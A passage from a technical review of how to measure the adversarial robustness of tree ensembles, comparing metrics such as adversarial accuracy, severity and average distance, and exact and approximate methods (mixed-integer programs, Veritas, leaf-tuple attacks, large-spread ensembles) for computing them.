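With a budget of 0.2, P's frequency is 100 per cent and Q's is still 60, so Q ranks first. P's severity is 0.12 and Q's is 0.02, so the attacker needs a change six times as large to defeat P as to defeat Q. This difference does not matter if the attacker certainly has a budget of 0.2. But if the real limit might be 0.1, ranking by frequency at 0.2 selects the wrong model.

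The argument for ignoring large distances therefore depends on how well the evaluator knows the budget. With images, the evaluator can at least look at the altered picture. For tabular data, researchers have mostly chosen budgets arbitrarily, as Gerlach and colleagues complained.

Severity can get worse when a model improves. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and a model has two vulnerable points, at distances 0.02 and 0.09, so its severity is their average, 0.055. If further training moves the farther point to 0.11, that point drops out of the average and severity falls to 0.02, although neither distance has shrunk. This may have happened to Bastani and colleagues' network for handwritten digits. Two rounds of training on adversarial examples lowered its frequency from 7.15 to 5.03 per cent, but its severity went from 12.4 to 11.7 pixel levels, which is nominally worse.

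The argument for measuring distances is that they don't require a perturbation budget. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) make this point in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, where they contrast adversarial frequency with the expected distance to the nearest adversarial example. They call this expected distance "adversarial severity", but the metric Bastani and colleagues call severity depends on the budget. The average distance is independent of the budget only if it includes all points, however far they are from an adversarial example.

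That average doesn't require choosing a budget, but it gives all budgets equal weight, including those large enough to change the true class. Take one feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the true class is positive from 0.5 upwards. A stump with its threshold at 0.5 is perfect, and its mean distance over all points and its empirical robustness are both 0.25. Moving the threshold to 0.9 lowers the accuracy to 60 per cent but raises the mean over all points to 0.33 and the empirical robustness to 0.55. Much of this gain comes from inputs such as 0.3, which the worse stump still classifies as negative after an attacker has moved them to 0.8, where the true class is positive. Adversarial accuracy at a budget of 0.1 ranks the two stumps sensibly, at 80 per cent for the first and 50 per cent for the second.

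Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in practice in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by a vote over many noisy copies of it. It also gives a certified radius, the l2 distance within which the prediction provably can't change, up to a small chance of error. Results are usually summarized by the average radius, with misclassified points counted as zero, which equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. To raise this average, Sun and colleagues concentrated on inputs that were already easy, discarding the hard training examples partway through training and giving more weight to the easiest of the rest.

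On CIFAR-10, at one noise level, their model reached an average radius of 0.760, against 0.562 for ordinary training with noise. But it was certifiably correct on 54.8 per cent of test images at a radius of 0.25, against 57.6 per cent for the ordinary model, and its plain accuracy was more than nine points lower. It was ahead at every listed radius from 0.5 to 1.75, so it improved robustness only to larger changes.

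Sun and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using the average radius. Part of their argument applies only to smoothing, where the radius grows steeply as the vote among noisy copies of an input approaches unanimity, so a small gain on an easy input raises the average a lot. Distances in a tree ensemble do not depend on such a vote. The rest of the argument applies to tree ensembles too, because any average can rise through gains on points that were already safe.

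### The median, the capped average and the full curve

The median distance could be used instead of the mean. Adversarial accuracy is measured at a chosen budget, and the median is the budget at which that accuracy falls to 50 per cent. A few distant points can't inflate the median, and it stays finite as long as fewer than half the points have no adversarial example.

But the median reveals little about the most vulnerable points. A model with six distances of 0.12 and four of 0.001 has the same median as P, but an attacker with a budget of 0.01 defeats it on four points out of ten. A lower percentile would show this weakness. If the tenth percentile is 0.03, for example, about nine points in ten withstand any change smaller than that.

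Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, use the median as a unit of distance. In each run they picked 500 correctly classified test points at random and generated the closest adversarial example for each. They then generated more with budgets of two and five times the median distance, to test a detector against attacks of different strengths. Scaling budgets this way would not work for ranking models, because attacks with a budget equal to a model's own median succeed on about half of its points, whichever model it is.

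Another repair is to cap the distances, so that any distance above a limit $B$ counts as $B$. This capped average is the area under the curve from 0 to $B$. With a cap of 0.2, P has 0.12 and Q has 0.092, so P is ahead. The order changes once the cap exceeds 0.27. If the model classifies every point correctly, the capped average also combines Bastani and colleagues' two statistics into one number:

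$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(r_i, B) = \phi\,\mu + (1 - \phi)\,B$$

Here $\phi$ and $\mu$ are the frequency and severity at budget $B$. Unlike severity alone, this number can't fall when a distance grows.

With the cap, we must again choose a limit, but we can use the data to choose it. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest l-infinity distance between two examples of different classes, with features scaled from 0 to 1. It was 0.88 for handwritten digits, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for German traffic signs. It was 0.26 for their only dataset without images, which has 561 features from smartphone sensors that record human activity.

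Accuracy and robustness must conflict once the attack budget reaches half the smallest distance between two examples of different classes, rather than the full distance. At that budget, an attacker can move either example to the midpoint between them, and the model can assign that point to only one class. For the activity data, a budget cap of 0.13 would be a reasonable start, though a single mislabelled example could make the smallest distance far too small.

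Plotting the whole curve avoids the choice, and both Risse and colleagues and Sun and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy across many budgets or radii. Few of the papers they reviewed did so. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget. Sun and colleagues examined ten papers on smoothing that claimed the best results to date, and seven based the claim on the average radius alone.

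A curve can also show that a model withstands attacks up to the budget it was trained for but not much larger ones. Risse and colleagues saw the slope change near the training budget for networks trained on digits and on pictures of clothing, and they interpreted this as a possible sign of overfitting to that budget. P is an extreme case, since its adversarial accuracy falls from 100 per cent at a budget of 0.1 to zero at 0.13.

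When the curves cross, however, they don't rank the models. Scionis and colleagues propose a ranking that needs no reference budget. For each test point, they take the largest distance that any of the compared models achieves, then divide the area under each model's curve by the area under the curve of these largest distances. Because the divisor is the same for every model, this ranks the models by their average distance over all points. P scores 0.38 and Q scores 0.81, so Q is ahead for the same reason as before.

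A curve also doesn't show which points are vulnerable. Two loan models can have identical curves even though one fails on applicants across the population and the other fails mainly on young applicants. *Towards an Intrinsic Definition of Robustness for a Classifier* (2020) criticizes the mean for a related reason, that distances depend on how difficult and how typical each point is, and proposes a score that accounts for this. A simpler precaution is to draw a separate curve for each class or group. *RRISE* (2026), a study of estimated radii for smoothed classifiers, separately reports the number of borderline inputs and their average radius.

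The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. A single adversarial accuracy value needs only a yes or no for each test point, while the full curve, like the mean and the median, usually needs the distances themselves. Risse and colleagues found that approximating these distances for large neural networks takes a great deal of computation.

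## Computing the distance to the nearest adversarial example

The right way to compute these distances depends on the size of the model. A single tree has few enough leaves that an evaluator can check them all. An exact method for an ensemble has to search combinations of leaves, and for the largest ensembles an evaluator may have to accept bounds on the distance instead. Points that the model already misclassifies get a distance of zero and need no search.

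### A single tree

Chen and colleagues find the box for each leaf of a tree by working down from the root, whose box is the whole input space. At each split, the left child gets the part of the box up to the threshold and the right child gets the rest. The evaluator then takes the smallest distance from the test point to the box of any leaf with the wrong class.

With $n$ nodes and $d$ features, this takes time proportional to $n \times d$. Chen and colleagues reduce it to $n$ by computing the distances on the way down the tree. A child's box differs from its parent's in only one feature, and cutting an interval can't bring it closer to the test point. So the child's distance is the larger of the parent's distance and the new gap in the feature just split.

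For an applicant with income 0.56 and seniority 0.45, the nearest adversarial distance in tree B of the loan model alone is 0.05. The root compares seniority with 0.4, and its left child is a leaf that denies the loan, at distance 0.05. The right child's box contains the applicant, so its distance is zero. That node compares income with 0.2, and its leaf for lower incomes, which also denies the loan, is at distance 0.36. Since distances never shrink on the way down the tree, software can skip any branch that is already farther away than the nearest denying leaf found so far.

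There is no reason to use a heuristic attack on a single tree, and the error from doing so can be large. Yang and colleagues ran the same three attacks as on the forest cover data on a tree that separates classes 0 and 6 of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The average distance was 0.189 with the older heuristic, 0.134 with the query-only attack and 0.079 with the exact attack. (They had reduced each picture to 25 principal components, so these are changes in the components and not in pixel brightness.)

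Dividing such figures by a fixed factor would not correct them, because the overestimate varies by dataset. Across Yang and colleagues' nine datasets, the average distance found for a single tree was 1.3 to 2.0 times the exact average with the query-only attack and 1.15 to 5 times with the older heuristic.

### The mixed-integer program

For ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues write the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a list of linear constraints on some variables, a few or many of which must be whole numbers, together with a linear quantity to minimize. A general-purpose solver then finds the minimum. Their program has three kinds of variables:

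- A split variable for each distinct test in the ensemble. It is 1 if the altered input's feature is below the threshold and 0 if it isn't. Trees that contain the same test share the variable.
- A leaf variable for each leaf, which is 1 if the altered input ends in that leaf and 0 otherwise.
- A single variable $b$ for the l-infinity distance.

The three-stump ensemble from earlier is small enough to write out in full. Let $p_1$ stand for "$x_1$ is below 0.40", $p_2$ for "$x_1$ is below 0.70" and $q$ for "$x_2$ is below 0.60". For point A, at (0.80, 0.70) with a score of +4.5, the program is

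$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimize} \quad & b \\
\text{subject to} \quad & p_1 \le p_2 \\
& 4.5 - 4p_1 - 3p_2 - 2q \le 0 \\
& 0.3\,p_1 + 0.1\,p_2 \le b \\
& 0.1\,q \le b \\
& p_1, p_2, q \in \{0, 1\}
\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint keeps the splits consistent, because a value below 0.40 is also below 0.70. The second is the misclassification constraint. Its left side is the ensemble's score, which falls by 4, 3 or 2 when the input crosses the corresponding threshold. The next two require $b$ to be at least as large as the change to each feature. Moving $x_1$ just below 0.70 changes it by 0.1, and moving it below 0.40 changes it by another 0.3.

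Setting $p_2$ and $q$ to 1 and $p_1$ to 0 satisfies every constraint with $b = 0.10$. The only alternative is to set both $p_1$ and $p_2$ to 1, which requires $b = 0.40$. The minimum is therefore 0.10, the same distance as before.

Stumps don't need leaf variables, because one test determines the leaf. Deeper trees do. In tree A of the loan model, let $p$ stand for "income is below 0.5" and $s$ for "seniority is below 0.8". The leaf variables $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_3$ belong to the leaves with values −2, +3 and +1. The constraints are

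$$l_1 + l_2 + l_3 = 1, \qquad l_1 = p, \qquad l_2 \le s \le 1 - l_3$$

The first constraint makes exactly one leaf active, and the second links the root's test to the leaf directly below it. The third forces $s$ to be 1 if the +3 leaf is active and 0 if the +1 leaf is active. If the −2 leaf is active, $s$ can take either value, because this tree then doesn't use the seniority test. The tree contributes $-2l_1 + 3l_2 + l_3$ to the score.

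A solver usually begins by letting the split variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy. For point A, the best fractional solution has $p_2 = q = 0.9$ and $b = 0.09$. Allowing fractions only adds possibilities, so 0.09 is a lower bound on the true distance. The solver then fixes a variable, here $p_2$, at 0 and at 1 in turn. With $p_2 = 0$, $p_1$ must also be 0 and the score stays positive, which rules out this case. With $p_2 = 1$, $b$ is at least 0.10, and setting $q$ to 1 achieves that value. The lower bound now equals the best solution found, so 0.10 is the minimum distance. A large ensemble has thousands of split variables, and the number of cases to examine can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

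An evaluator can add constraints that valid inputs must obey. For example, if several yes-or-no features encode one category, Kantchelian and colleagues need only one more constraint to ensure that exactly one of those features is 1.

Every input the solver returns is also worth running through the model, because solvers accept constraints that hold only within a numerical tolerance. In addition, Kantchelian and colleagues' misclassification constraint accepts a score of exactly zero as an evasion from the negative class, although their classifier predicts the positive class only for scores above zero. Boosted trees rarely produce such a score, but a random forest whose trees vote can produce one through a tie.

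Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, timed the program on boosted models, using 20 threads. One test point took 0.013 seconds on a small breast-cancer dataset, about six minutes on MNIST and 52 minutes on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset. At the HIGGS rate, 500 test points would take 18 days. Models trained to be robust took longer on six of nine datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, the time rose from 15 to 74 minutes per point. Newer solvers and processors should be faster, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially.

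### Only a finite list of distances is possible

An evaluator can find the distance to the nearest adversarial example by repeatedly checking whether one exists within a given budget, rather than minimizing the distance directly. This works particularly well for trees because the distance can take only a limited number of values.

As before, $r(x)$ is the largest gap, across all features, between $x$ and the nearest box with the wrong class. That box is an overlap of leaf boxes, so every finite end of its intervals is a split threshold. Any gap that isn't zero therefore runs from $x_i$ to one of the thresholds $T_i$ that the ensemble applies to feature $i$, which means that

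$$r(x) \in \{0\} \cup \{\, |x_i - \tau| : \tau \in T_i,\ i = 1, \dots, d \,\}$$

Apart from zero, there are at most as many candidate distances as splits in the ensemble. An evaluator can sort them and run a binary search with a complete verifier, one that always returns a correct yes or no if it finishes. Each query should use a budget between two neighbouring candidates. The answer is the same everywhere between them, so it doesn't matter how the software treats ties.

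Point C of the three-stump ensemble is at (0.10, 0.20). It is 0.30 and 0.60 away from the two thresholds of $x_1$, and 0.40 away from the threshold of $x_2$. A query with a budget of 0.50 finds an adversarial example, so the distance is 0.30 or 0.40. A second query at 0.35 finds none, so the distance is exactly 0.40.

The number of queries grows slowly with the size of the model. A tree of depth 8 has at most 255 splits, so 300 such trees have at most 76,500. This is between $2^{16}$ (65,536) and $2^{17}$ (131,072), so 17 queries are enough, even when no adversarial example exists at any distance.

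Repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 1 takes about as many queries as searching the list of gaps, but it gives only a range for the distance. After ten halvings, the range is about 0.001 wide, more than six times the budget of 0.00015 that Gerlach and colleagues fitted for fraud detection. Searching the list avoids this problem.

### Veritas and what its bounds prove

The running time of the binary search depends mostly on the verifier. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, present Veritas, a verifier that looks for the highest score the ensemble can reach within the budget. For a test point in the negative class, a maximum below zero proves that no adversarial example exists within that budget. For a point in the positive class, Veritas looks for the lowest score instead.

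Veritas first discards every leaf whose box is out of reach. The sum of the highest remaining leaf value in each tree is then an upper bound on the score. For point C at a budget of 0.35, $x_1$ can rise to 0.45 and $x_2$ to 0.55. The highest reachable leaf values are +2, −1 and −1.5. Their sum is −0.5, which is negative, so no adversarial example exists. At a budget of 0.50, the second value becomes +1 and the sum is +1.5. The three leaves' boxes overlap within reach, so every input in that overlap is an adversarial example.

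In a larger ensemble, the best leaves of different trees often don't overlap, which makes the sum of their values too high to prove anything. Veritas therefore builds up combinations one tree at a time. For each partial combination, it adds the values of the chosen leaves to the highest compatible leaf value in each remaining tree. This estimate is never lower than any score the combination can lead to. Veritas always extends the combination with the highest estimate, a strategy known as A* search. The highest remaining estimate is always an upper bound on the ensemble's score, and it tightens as the search continues.

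This search may take a long time to complete a combination. To find concrete adversarial examples sooner, Devos and colleagues multiply the estimate for the remaining trees by a factor below one, which favours combinations that are nearly complete.

If the search runs out of time before finding the exact maximum, its bounds may still answer the query. An upper bound below zero proves that there is no adversarial example within the budget, and a complete combination with a positive score proves that there is one. With neither, the query remains open. A binary search that treats open queries as "yes" ends with a lower bound on the distance, and the closest adversarial example it finds gives an upper bound.

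These two bounds often determine the exact distance. Suppose Veritas has proved that no adversarial example exists within 0.031 and has found one at 0.034. If only one candidate gap lies in that range, that gap must be the distance.

Devos and colleagues used a similar argument on a boosted model for MNIST with 50 trees of depth 5. They ran 1,260 searches of ten steps each, with a limit of ten seconds per step. The pixels were whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a search could determine the distance by finding an adversarial example within a distance just above a whole number and proving that none existed within a distance just below it. 99 per cent of the searches did so. Chen and colleagues' multi-level verifier, which merges trees in groups, gave a weaker lower bound on the distance in 15.5 per cent of the searches and the same bound in the rest.

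Each of these searches targeted one particular wrong digit. To get the distance to the nearest adversarial example for a ten-digit model, an evaluator has to take the smallest distance over all nine wrong digits.

### Faster attacks and the size of their error

When exact search is too slow, Yang and colleagues' approximate region-based attack can still find close adversarial examples. It takes the nearest training points whose labels differ from the test point's, finds the box that contains each one, and computes the point in each box closest to the test point. For random forests, Yang and colleagues used 100 training points.

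Each box found this way contains a training point with a different label. Yang and colleagues argue that the box therefore has the wrong class, but this is true only if the model classifies that point correctly, so the software has to check the prediction. The attack also misses any box without a training point in it, and the vast majority of boxes in a large ensemble have none.

The leaf-tuple attack of Zhang and colleagues starts from any adversarial example and moves it closer to the test point. The attack represents each example by the tuple of leaves it reaches, one per tree. At every step, it searches the tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree and switches to the one closest to the test point that still gives the wrong class. It stops when no such switch reduces the distance. Reaching a closer example may require changing the leaves of two trees at once, so Zhang and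 colleagues start from 20 random adversarial examples and keep the closest result.

They compared several attacks with the exact program on ordinary boosted models. Cube is Andriushchenko and Hein's attack, which randomly moves a few features to the edge of the budget and keeps the change if it weakens the correct prediction. HSJA uses only the model's predictions. The distances are averages.

| Dataset | Exact | Leaf-tuple | Cube | HSJA | Region-based | Time per point, exact | Time per point, leaf-tuple |
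|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.530 | 0.256 | 0.247 | 0.013 s | 0.001 s |
| Forest cover | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.074 | 0.086 | 10 min | 0.04 s |
| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.117 | 0.983 | 6 min | 0.24 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0.607 | 15 min | 0.37 s |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.099 | 52 min | 0.04 s |

For the last four datasets, Zhang and colleagues ran the exact program on only 50 test points and most of the attacks on 500, so the ratios there are approximate, but they are still large enough to matter. On MNIST, the leaf-tuple attack gives about twice the exact distance, and the region-based attack gives 70 times the exact distance. The region-based attack probably does badly because two images of different digits almost always differ strongly in at least one pixel that the model uses. Yang and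 colleagues had reduced their images to 25 components, which makes this less of a problem.

These attacks can overestimate the distance but never underestimate it, so it is safe to run several and keep the smallest result for each point. This helps because the attacks fail on different data. For example, Cube ranks second to the leaf-tuple attack on four of the datasets in the table but last on breast cancer.

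The size of the error also depends on the model. On MNIST, the leaf-tuple attack's average was about double the exact value for the ordinary model, but only 7 per cent too high for a robustly trained one (0.290 against 0.270). The robust model's average distance is therefore 10 times the ordinary model's by the attack's figures, but about 19 times by the exact figures.

Running a fast attack first also shortens an exact search, because only candidate gaps smaller than the distance it finds still need checking. In the earlier example of greyscale images with thresholds midway between pixel values, every gap is an odd multiple of 1/510. If an attack finds an adversarial example at 15/510, or about 0.029, only seven smaller gaps remain. Three queries to a complete verifier then give the exact distance.

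### Searches that do not return the nearest example

Some methods find adversarial examples quickly and reliably but give misleading distances. Cascioli and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples for a given ensemble tend to change the same few features. On MNIST and a web-spam dataset, fewer than a tenth of the features changed in more than 5 per cent of the adversarial examples. Their method identifies these features from the first few hundred test points, then allows only them to change in later searches. Because the other features keep their original values, the software can delete every branch that the altered input can no longer reach, which made the search up to 35 times as fast.

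The full ensemble also misclassifies any adversarial example found this way. But the nearest one may require changing a feature outside the subset, in which case the search returns a more distant one or none. For example, if only $x_1$ may change, the distance for point A is 0.40 instead of 0.10. Cascioli and colleagues therefore describe the empirical robustness computed this way with an exact solver as an overestimate.

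They also have a mixed version, which searches all features if the restricted search finds nothing or runs out of time. It is safe for deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed budget, but it still overestimates distances because it accepts any example the restricted search finds without checking whether the full ensemble has a closer one. To find the distance, an evaluator still needs a full search, which can use that example's distance as an upper bound.

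Cascioli and colleagues used Veritas to maximize the model's confidence in the wrong class within a fixed budget for each dataset. This kind of search returns the adversarial example that the model misclassifies most confidently, which may be much farther from the original input than the nearest one.

The measured distance depends on the budget, even for the same model and test point. With a budget of 0.45, the most confident error for point A is in the region where $x_1$ is below 0.40 and $x_2$ is below 0.60, at a distance of 0.40 and with a score of −4.5. The nearest error is at a distance of 0.10, but its score is only −0.5, so the search does not return it. With a budget of 0.20, the more confident error is out of reach, and the search can return the nearest one.

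Cascioli and colleagues explain that Veritas does not look for the closest adversarial example, though they report its average distances as empirical robustness. In their results, the restricted searches with Veritas typically gave slightly smaller average distances than the full search. That would be impossible if both returned the nearest adversarial example, because a search over fewer features can't find a closer one. To measure the distance with Veritas, an evaluator should vary the budget in a binary search, as Devos and colleagues did.

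### Timeouts and points without an adversarial example

A search that runs out of time shows that a point is vulnerable only if it has already found an adversarial example. Otherwise, the point's robustness remains unknown. Excluding points whose searches time out could bias the average, because they are the hardest to search and may well differ from the rest.

Suppose 95 out of 100 points have exact distances that average 0.050, and the solver times out on the other five with lower bounds of 0.08 and upper bounds of 0.20. Using the lower bounds for these five gives an average of 0.0515, and using the upper bounds gives 0.0575. The true average lies in that range, so leaving the five points out, which gives 0.050, underestimates it. It is better to report both ends of the range and the number of timeouts. If the ranges for two models overlap, they don't establish which model has the larger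 average distance.

When a mixed-integer solver stops early, its best solution so far gives an upper bound on the distance, and its fractional solutions give a lower bound. If the solver has not found a solution yet, any fast attack can provide the upper bound.

A limit on the total running time distorts the average less than a limit on the time per point. If the test points are in random order and the evaluator stops after 200 of 1,000, those 200 are still close to a random sample. The average is less precise, but the limit doesn't selectively exclude the hardest points.

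Kantchelian and colleagues' solver could not finish on the hardened boosted model, so they gave it a starting solution from a fast attack and reported the best solution after an hour. The reported distances are therefore upper bounds. This strengthens their finding that hardening made the model easier to evade under l-infinity, because the true distances can be no larger. Their finding that the model seemed very hard to evade under l0 is less certain, since a longer search might have found closer examples.

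Some points may have no adversarial example at any distance if the evaluator fixes some features or limits the valid inputs. For example, in the loan model with both trees, an applicant with an income of 0.56 who can change only their seniority will always get the loan. If every feature can change freely and the model predicts both classes somewhere, every point has an adversarial example.

If a point has no adversarial example, its distance is infinite, and so is any average that includes it. Leaving out such points would remove the cases in which the model is most robust and make it look weaker. An evaluator should instead report the number of such points and either the median or a capped average, both of which can handle infinite distances. The same applies if the search covers only budgets up to some limit and finds no adversarial example. The evaluator then knows only that the distance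 is at least that limit, which is enough to compute an average capped there.

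## Computing adversarial accuracy at a fixed budget

To compute adversarial accuracy at one budget, an evaluator only needs to determine whether each correctly classified test point has an adversarial example within that budget. The search can stop as soon as it finds an adversarial example, even if a closer one exists, or proves that there is none.

Gerlach and colleagues describe this as replacing an optimization problem with a feasibility problem, which they call potentially much easier. How much easier depends on the point. If its nearest adversarial example is at distance 0.01 and the budget is 0.1, an attack that overestimates the distance fivefold still gives the right answer. If the nearest example is at 0.099, the search may take almost as long as finding the distance.

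Measuring accuracy at a new budget requires new searches only for the points that earlier answers don't settle. A point that is safe at 0.1 is also safe at 0.05, and a point that fails at 0.1 also fails at 0.2. An evaluator who wants results at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 can therefore start with 0.1, then try 0.2 on the points that survived and 0.05 on those that failed. This takes two queries per point instead of three. With seven budgets, testing the middle remaining budget each time takes three queries per point instead of seven.

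### Reachable leaves in a single tree

For a single tree, Vos and Verwer check whether the attacker can reach any leaf that predicts a wrong class. An efficient way is to start with a box that spans $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$ in each feature, cut it at each threshold on the way down the tree, and skip any branch that receives no part of it. Chen and colleagues cut up the whole input space in the same way.

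For the loan applicant with income 0.56 and seniority 0.45, a budget of 0.07 allows any seniority from 0.38 to 0.52. In tree B, seniorities in this range below 0.4 lead to a leaf that denies the loan, so an attack succeeds and the check can stop. With a budget of 0.04, the whole box ends in the leaf that approves the loan, so no attack within the budget changes the decision.

Vos and Verwer let users set separate limits for each feature and specify that only one class attacks. For example, a spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail, but ordinary senders have no reason to want their mail in the spam folder. The evaluator then checks reachable leaves only for spam and uses the model's normal predictions for everything else. This restriction can raise adversarial accuracy but not lower it, so a report should state which classes the attacker can alter.

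Vos and Verwer measured the adversarial accuracy of trees of depth four on 14 datasets, with a budget of 0.1 and an attacker who could alter samples from both classes. Ordinary trees scored between 4.9 per cent, on sonar echoes, and 93.0 per cent, on banknotes. Vos and Verwer's robust trees scored 43.2 and 94.3 per cent on the same two datasets.

### Ensembles and the sum of the worst leaves

An evaluator can determine exactly whether an ensemble has an adversarial example within the budget by replacing the distance variable in the mixed-integer program with the budget and dropping the minimization. Devos and colleagues' Veritas needs only one query.

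A fixed budget also makes the program smaller, because the solver can fix the outcome of every test whose threshold is out of reach. In the three-stump ensemble, a budget of 0.07 reaches no threshold from point A at (0.80, 0.70), so the score stays at +4.5 and no search is needed. A budget of 0.20 reaches two of the three thresholds, and the solver can stop once it has tried crossing both.

Ensembles of stumps don't need a solver. Andriushchenko and Hein group the stumps by feature, find the worst value each feature can contribute within its range, and add these values up. For point A at 0.20, the two stumps on $x_1$ contribute +3.5 if $x_1$ stays at 0.70 or above and +0.5 if it drops below. The stump on $x_2$ contributes −1 at worst, so the worst total is −0.5, as before. With $T$ stumps, this takes time proportional to $T \log T$ per point, mostly for sorting the thresholds.

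For deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein use a bound instead. Let $y$ be the true class, written as +1 or −1, and let the ensemble's score $F$ be the sum of the trees $f_1, \dots, f_T$. Then

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,F(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \, \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} y\,f_t(x+\delta)$$

Veritas starts its search with a sum like the one on the right side. The sum takes the worst reachable leaf of each tree separately, as if the attacker could send a different input to each tree, so it is never higher than the true worst score. If the sum is positive, the point is provably safe; otherwise, the point may or may not be safe.

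The loan model shows how the bound can fail on a safe point. Suppose an applicant has income 0.9 and seniority 0.6, and the budget is 0.25. Seniority can then range from 0.35 to 0.85, and income can't fall below 0.65. The worst reachable leaf of tree A is +1, which requires seniority of 0.8 or more, and the worst reachable leaf of tree B is −2, which requires seniority below 0.4. Their sum is −1, which would mean a denial, but no applicant can meet both conditions at once. The worst score the attacker can produce is +1, so the loan is safe.

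Counting every unproven point as an error gives an upper bound on the robust test error, and so a lower bound on adversarial accuracy. The calculation needs only one pass over the leaves of each tree. Andriushchenko and Hein report that the bound is quite tight in their experiments, but they train their trees to make it small, so it may be looser for an ordinary ensemble. The multi-level verifier of Chen and colleagues can tighten such bounds, and it gives a valid bound whenever it is stopped. They found it hundreds of times faster than the mixed-integer program.

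### Intervals from undecided points

Some points may remain undecided after an evaluator has tried both an attack and an incomplete verifier. If $s$ of the $n$ test points are provably safe and $u$ are undecided, then

$$\frac{s}{n} \;\le\; \mathrm{AA}_\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{s+u}{n}$$

Suppose a verifier checks 200 test points. It proves 150 safe, finds that 40 fail (including those the model misclassifies without any attack), and runs out of time on the other 10. Adversarial accuracy is then between 75 and 80 per cent.

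The attack alone gives only an upper bound of 80 per cent on adversarial accuracy, and the verifier alone gives only a lower bound of 75 per cent. Reporting 80 per cent as the result would treat every failed attack as a proof of safety. Leaving out the ten undecided points gives 150 out of 190, or 78.9 per cent, but this can bias the result, just as leaving out timeouts can bias an average distance.

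As with distances, running the quicker methods first saves time. A fast attack finds adversarial examples for many of the points that fail, and the sum of the worst leaves proves many of the safe points robust.

Some papers print such an interval as 0.775 ± 0.025, which readers could easily mistake for sampling error. The ± 0.025 covers only the uncertainty from the undecided points. Sampling error is larger here, at about six percentage points in either direction for 200 randomly chosen test points at 95 per cent confidence.

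More computing time narrows the interval only up to a point. Calzavara and Prezza, with two co-authors, ran SILVA, a verifier that is exact under l-infinity if it finishes, on an ordinary random forest that separates handwritten 2s from 6s. The forest had 101 trees of depth six, the budget was 0.015, and the test set had about 4,200 images. SILVA left 434 images undecided with a limit of one second per image, 190 with one minute, and 166 with either three or ten minutes. Memory also matters. In a separate run with the ten-minute limit, SILVA left 168 images undecided with 100 gigabytes of memory and 342 with four.

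The intervals can be much wider for boosted trees. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* reports results for SILVA, limited to ten seconds per point, on a web-spam model that was 99 per cent accurate. At a budget of 0.0008, SILVA could establish only that the model's adversarial accuracy was between 61 and 98 per cent.

### Ensembles trained for a fast check

Another way to avoid undecided points is to train a model that is easy to verify. Calzavara and Prezza's paper defines an ensemble as large-spread if any two thresholds for the same feature in different trees are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Thresholds within one tree may be closer.

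Within the budget, an attacker can move a feature anywhere in a window of width $2\varepsilon$. In a large-spread ensemble, this window can't contain thresholds from two different trees, so changing a feature can affect the path through at most one tree. Attacks on different trees therefore change different features, so the attacker can combine them. The combined change is only as large in l-infinity distance as the largest separate change, so it stays within the budget. One input can therefore reach the worst leaf of every tree, and the sum of the worst leaves is exact.

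In the loan model, the income thresholds of the two trees are 0.3 apart and the seniority thresholds are 0.4 apart. The model is therefore large-spread for any budget below 0.15. With a budget of 0.25, the sum was wrong because both seniority thresholds fell within the same window. With a budget of 0.07, the applicant at (0.56, 0.45) has a worst leaf of −2 in each tree. The sum is −4, and a single altered application produces that score.

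If the trees vote instead of adding up scores, the check counts the trees that have a reachable leaf with the wrong class. In a forest of 101 trees, the attacker wins if there are at least 51. Under l-infinity, both versions take time proportional to the number of nodes. For boosted ensembles under distances such as l1 and l2, the problem stays NP-hard even with a large spread, because the attacker has to divide one budget among the trees.

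Ordinary training doesn't produce such models. In Calzavara and Prezza's tests, any two trees in an ordinary forest violated the condition, apparently because the trees reuse the same important features and often the same thresholds. Their algorithm selects trees with few conflicts and pushes the conflicting thresholds apart. For boosted trees, *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* modifies LightGBM so that a new tree can't use a threshold too close to one in an earlier tree.

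The check took 129 seconds for the whole test set of 2s and 6s and left no image undecided. The large-spread forest had an adversarial accuracy of 94 per cent, against 62 to 72 per cent for the ordinary forest, and both had an accuracy of 99 per cent. On a malware dataset at the same budget, the large-spread condition lowered accuracy from 98 to 88 per cent but raised adversarial accuracy from 78 to 88 per cent. On web spam at a budget of 0.0006, it lowered accuracy from 94 to 85 per cent and raised adversarial accuracy by only one point, to 82 per cent.

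The boosted models kept their accuracy under l-infinity attacks. The large-spread model for web spam had an adversarial accuracy of 96 per cent at a budget of 0.0008. The ordinary model's interval runs from 61 to 98 per cent, so either model could be more robust. The large-spread model's advantage is that an evaluator can measure its robustness.

The difference in speed depends on the data. On 500 pictures of clothing at a budget of 0.015, SILVA took 3,448 seconds for an ordinary boosted ensemble, and the special check took four seconds for a large-spread ensemble of the same size. On handwritten digits at a budget of 0.01, SILVA took one second and the special check took 13. Gerlach and colleagues advise anyone choosing a robust training method to consider how long the resulting models take to verify.

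The fast check for a large-spread ensemble is also guaranteed to work only up to the budget for which the ensemble was trained. At larger budgets, the thresholds may be too close together, and an evaluator then needs a general verifier to compute the rest of the robustness curve.

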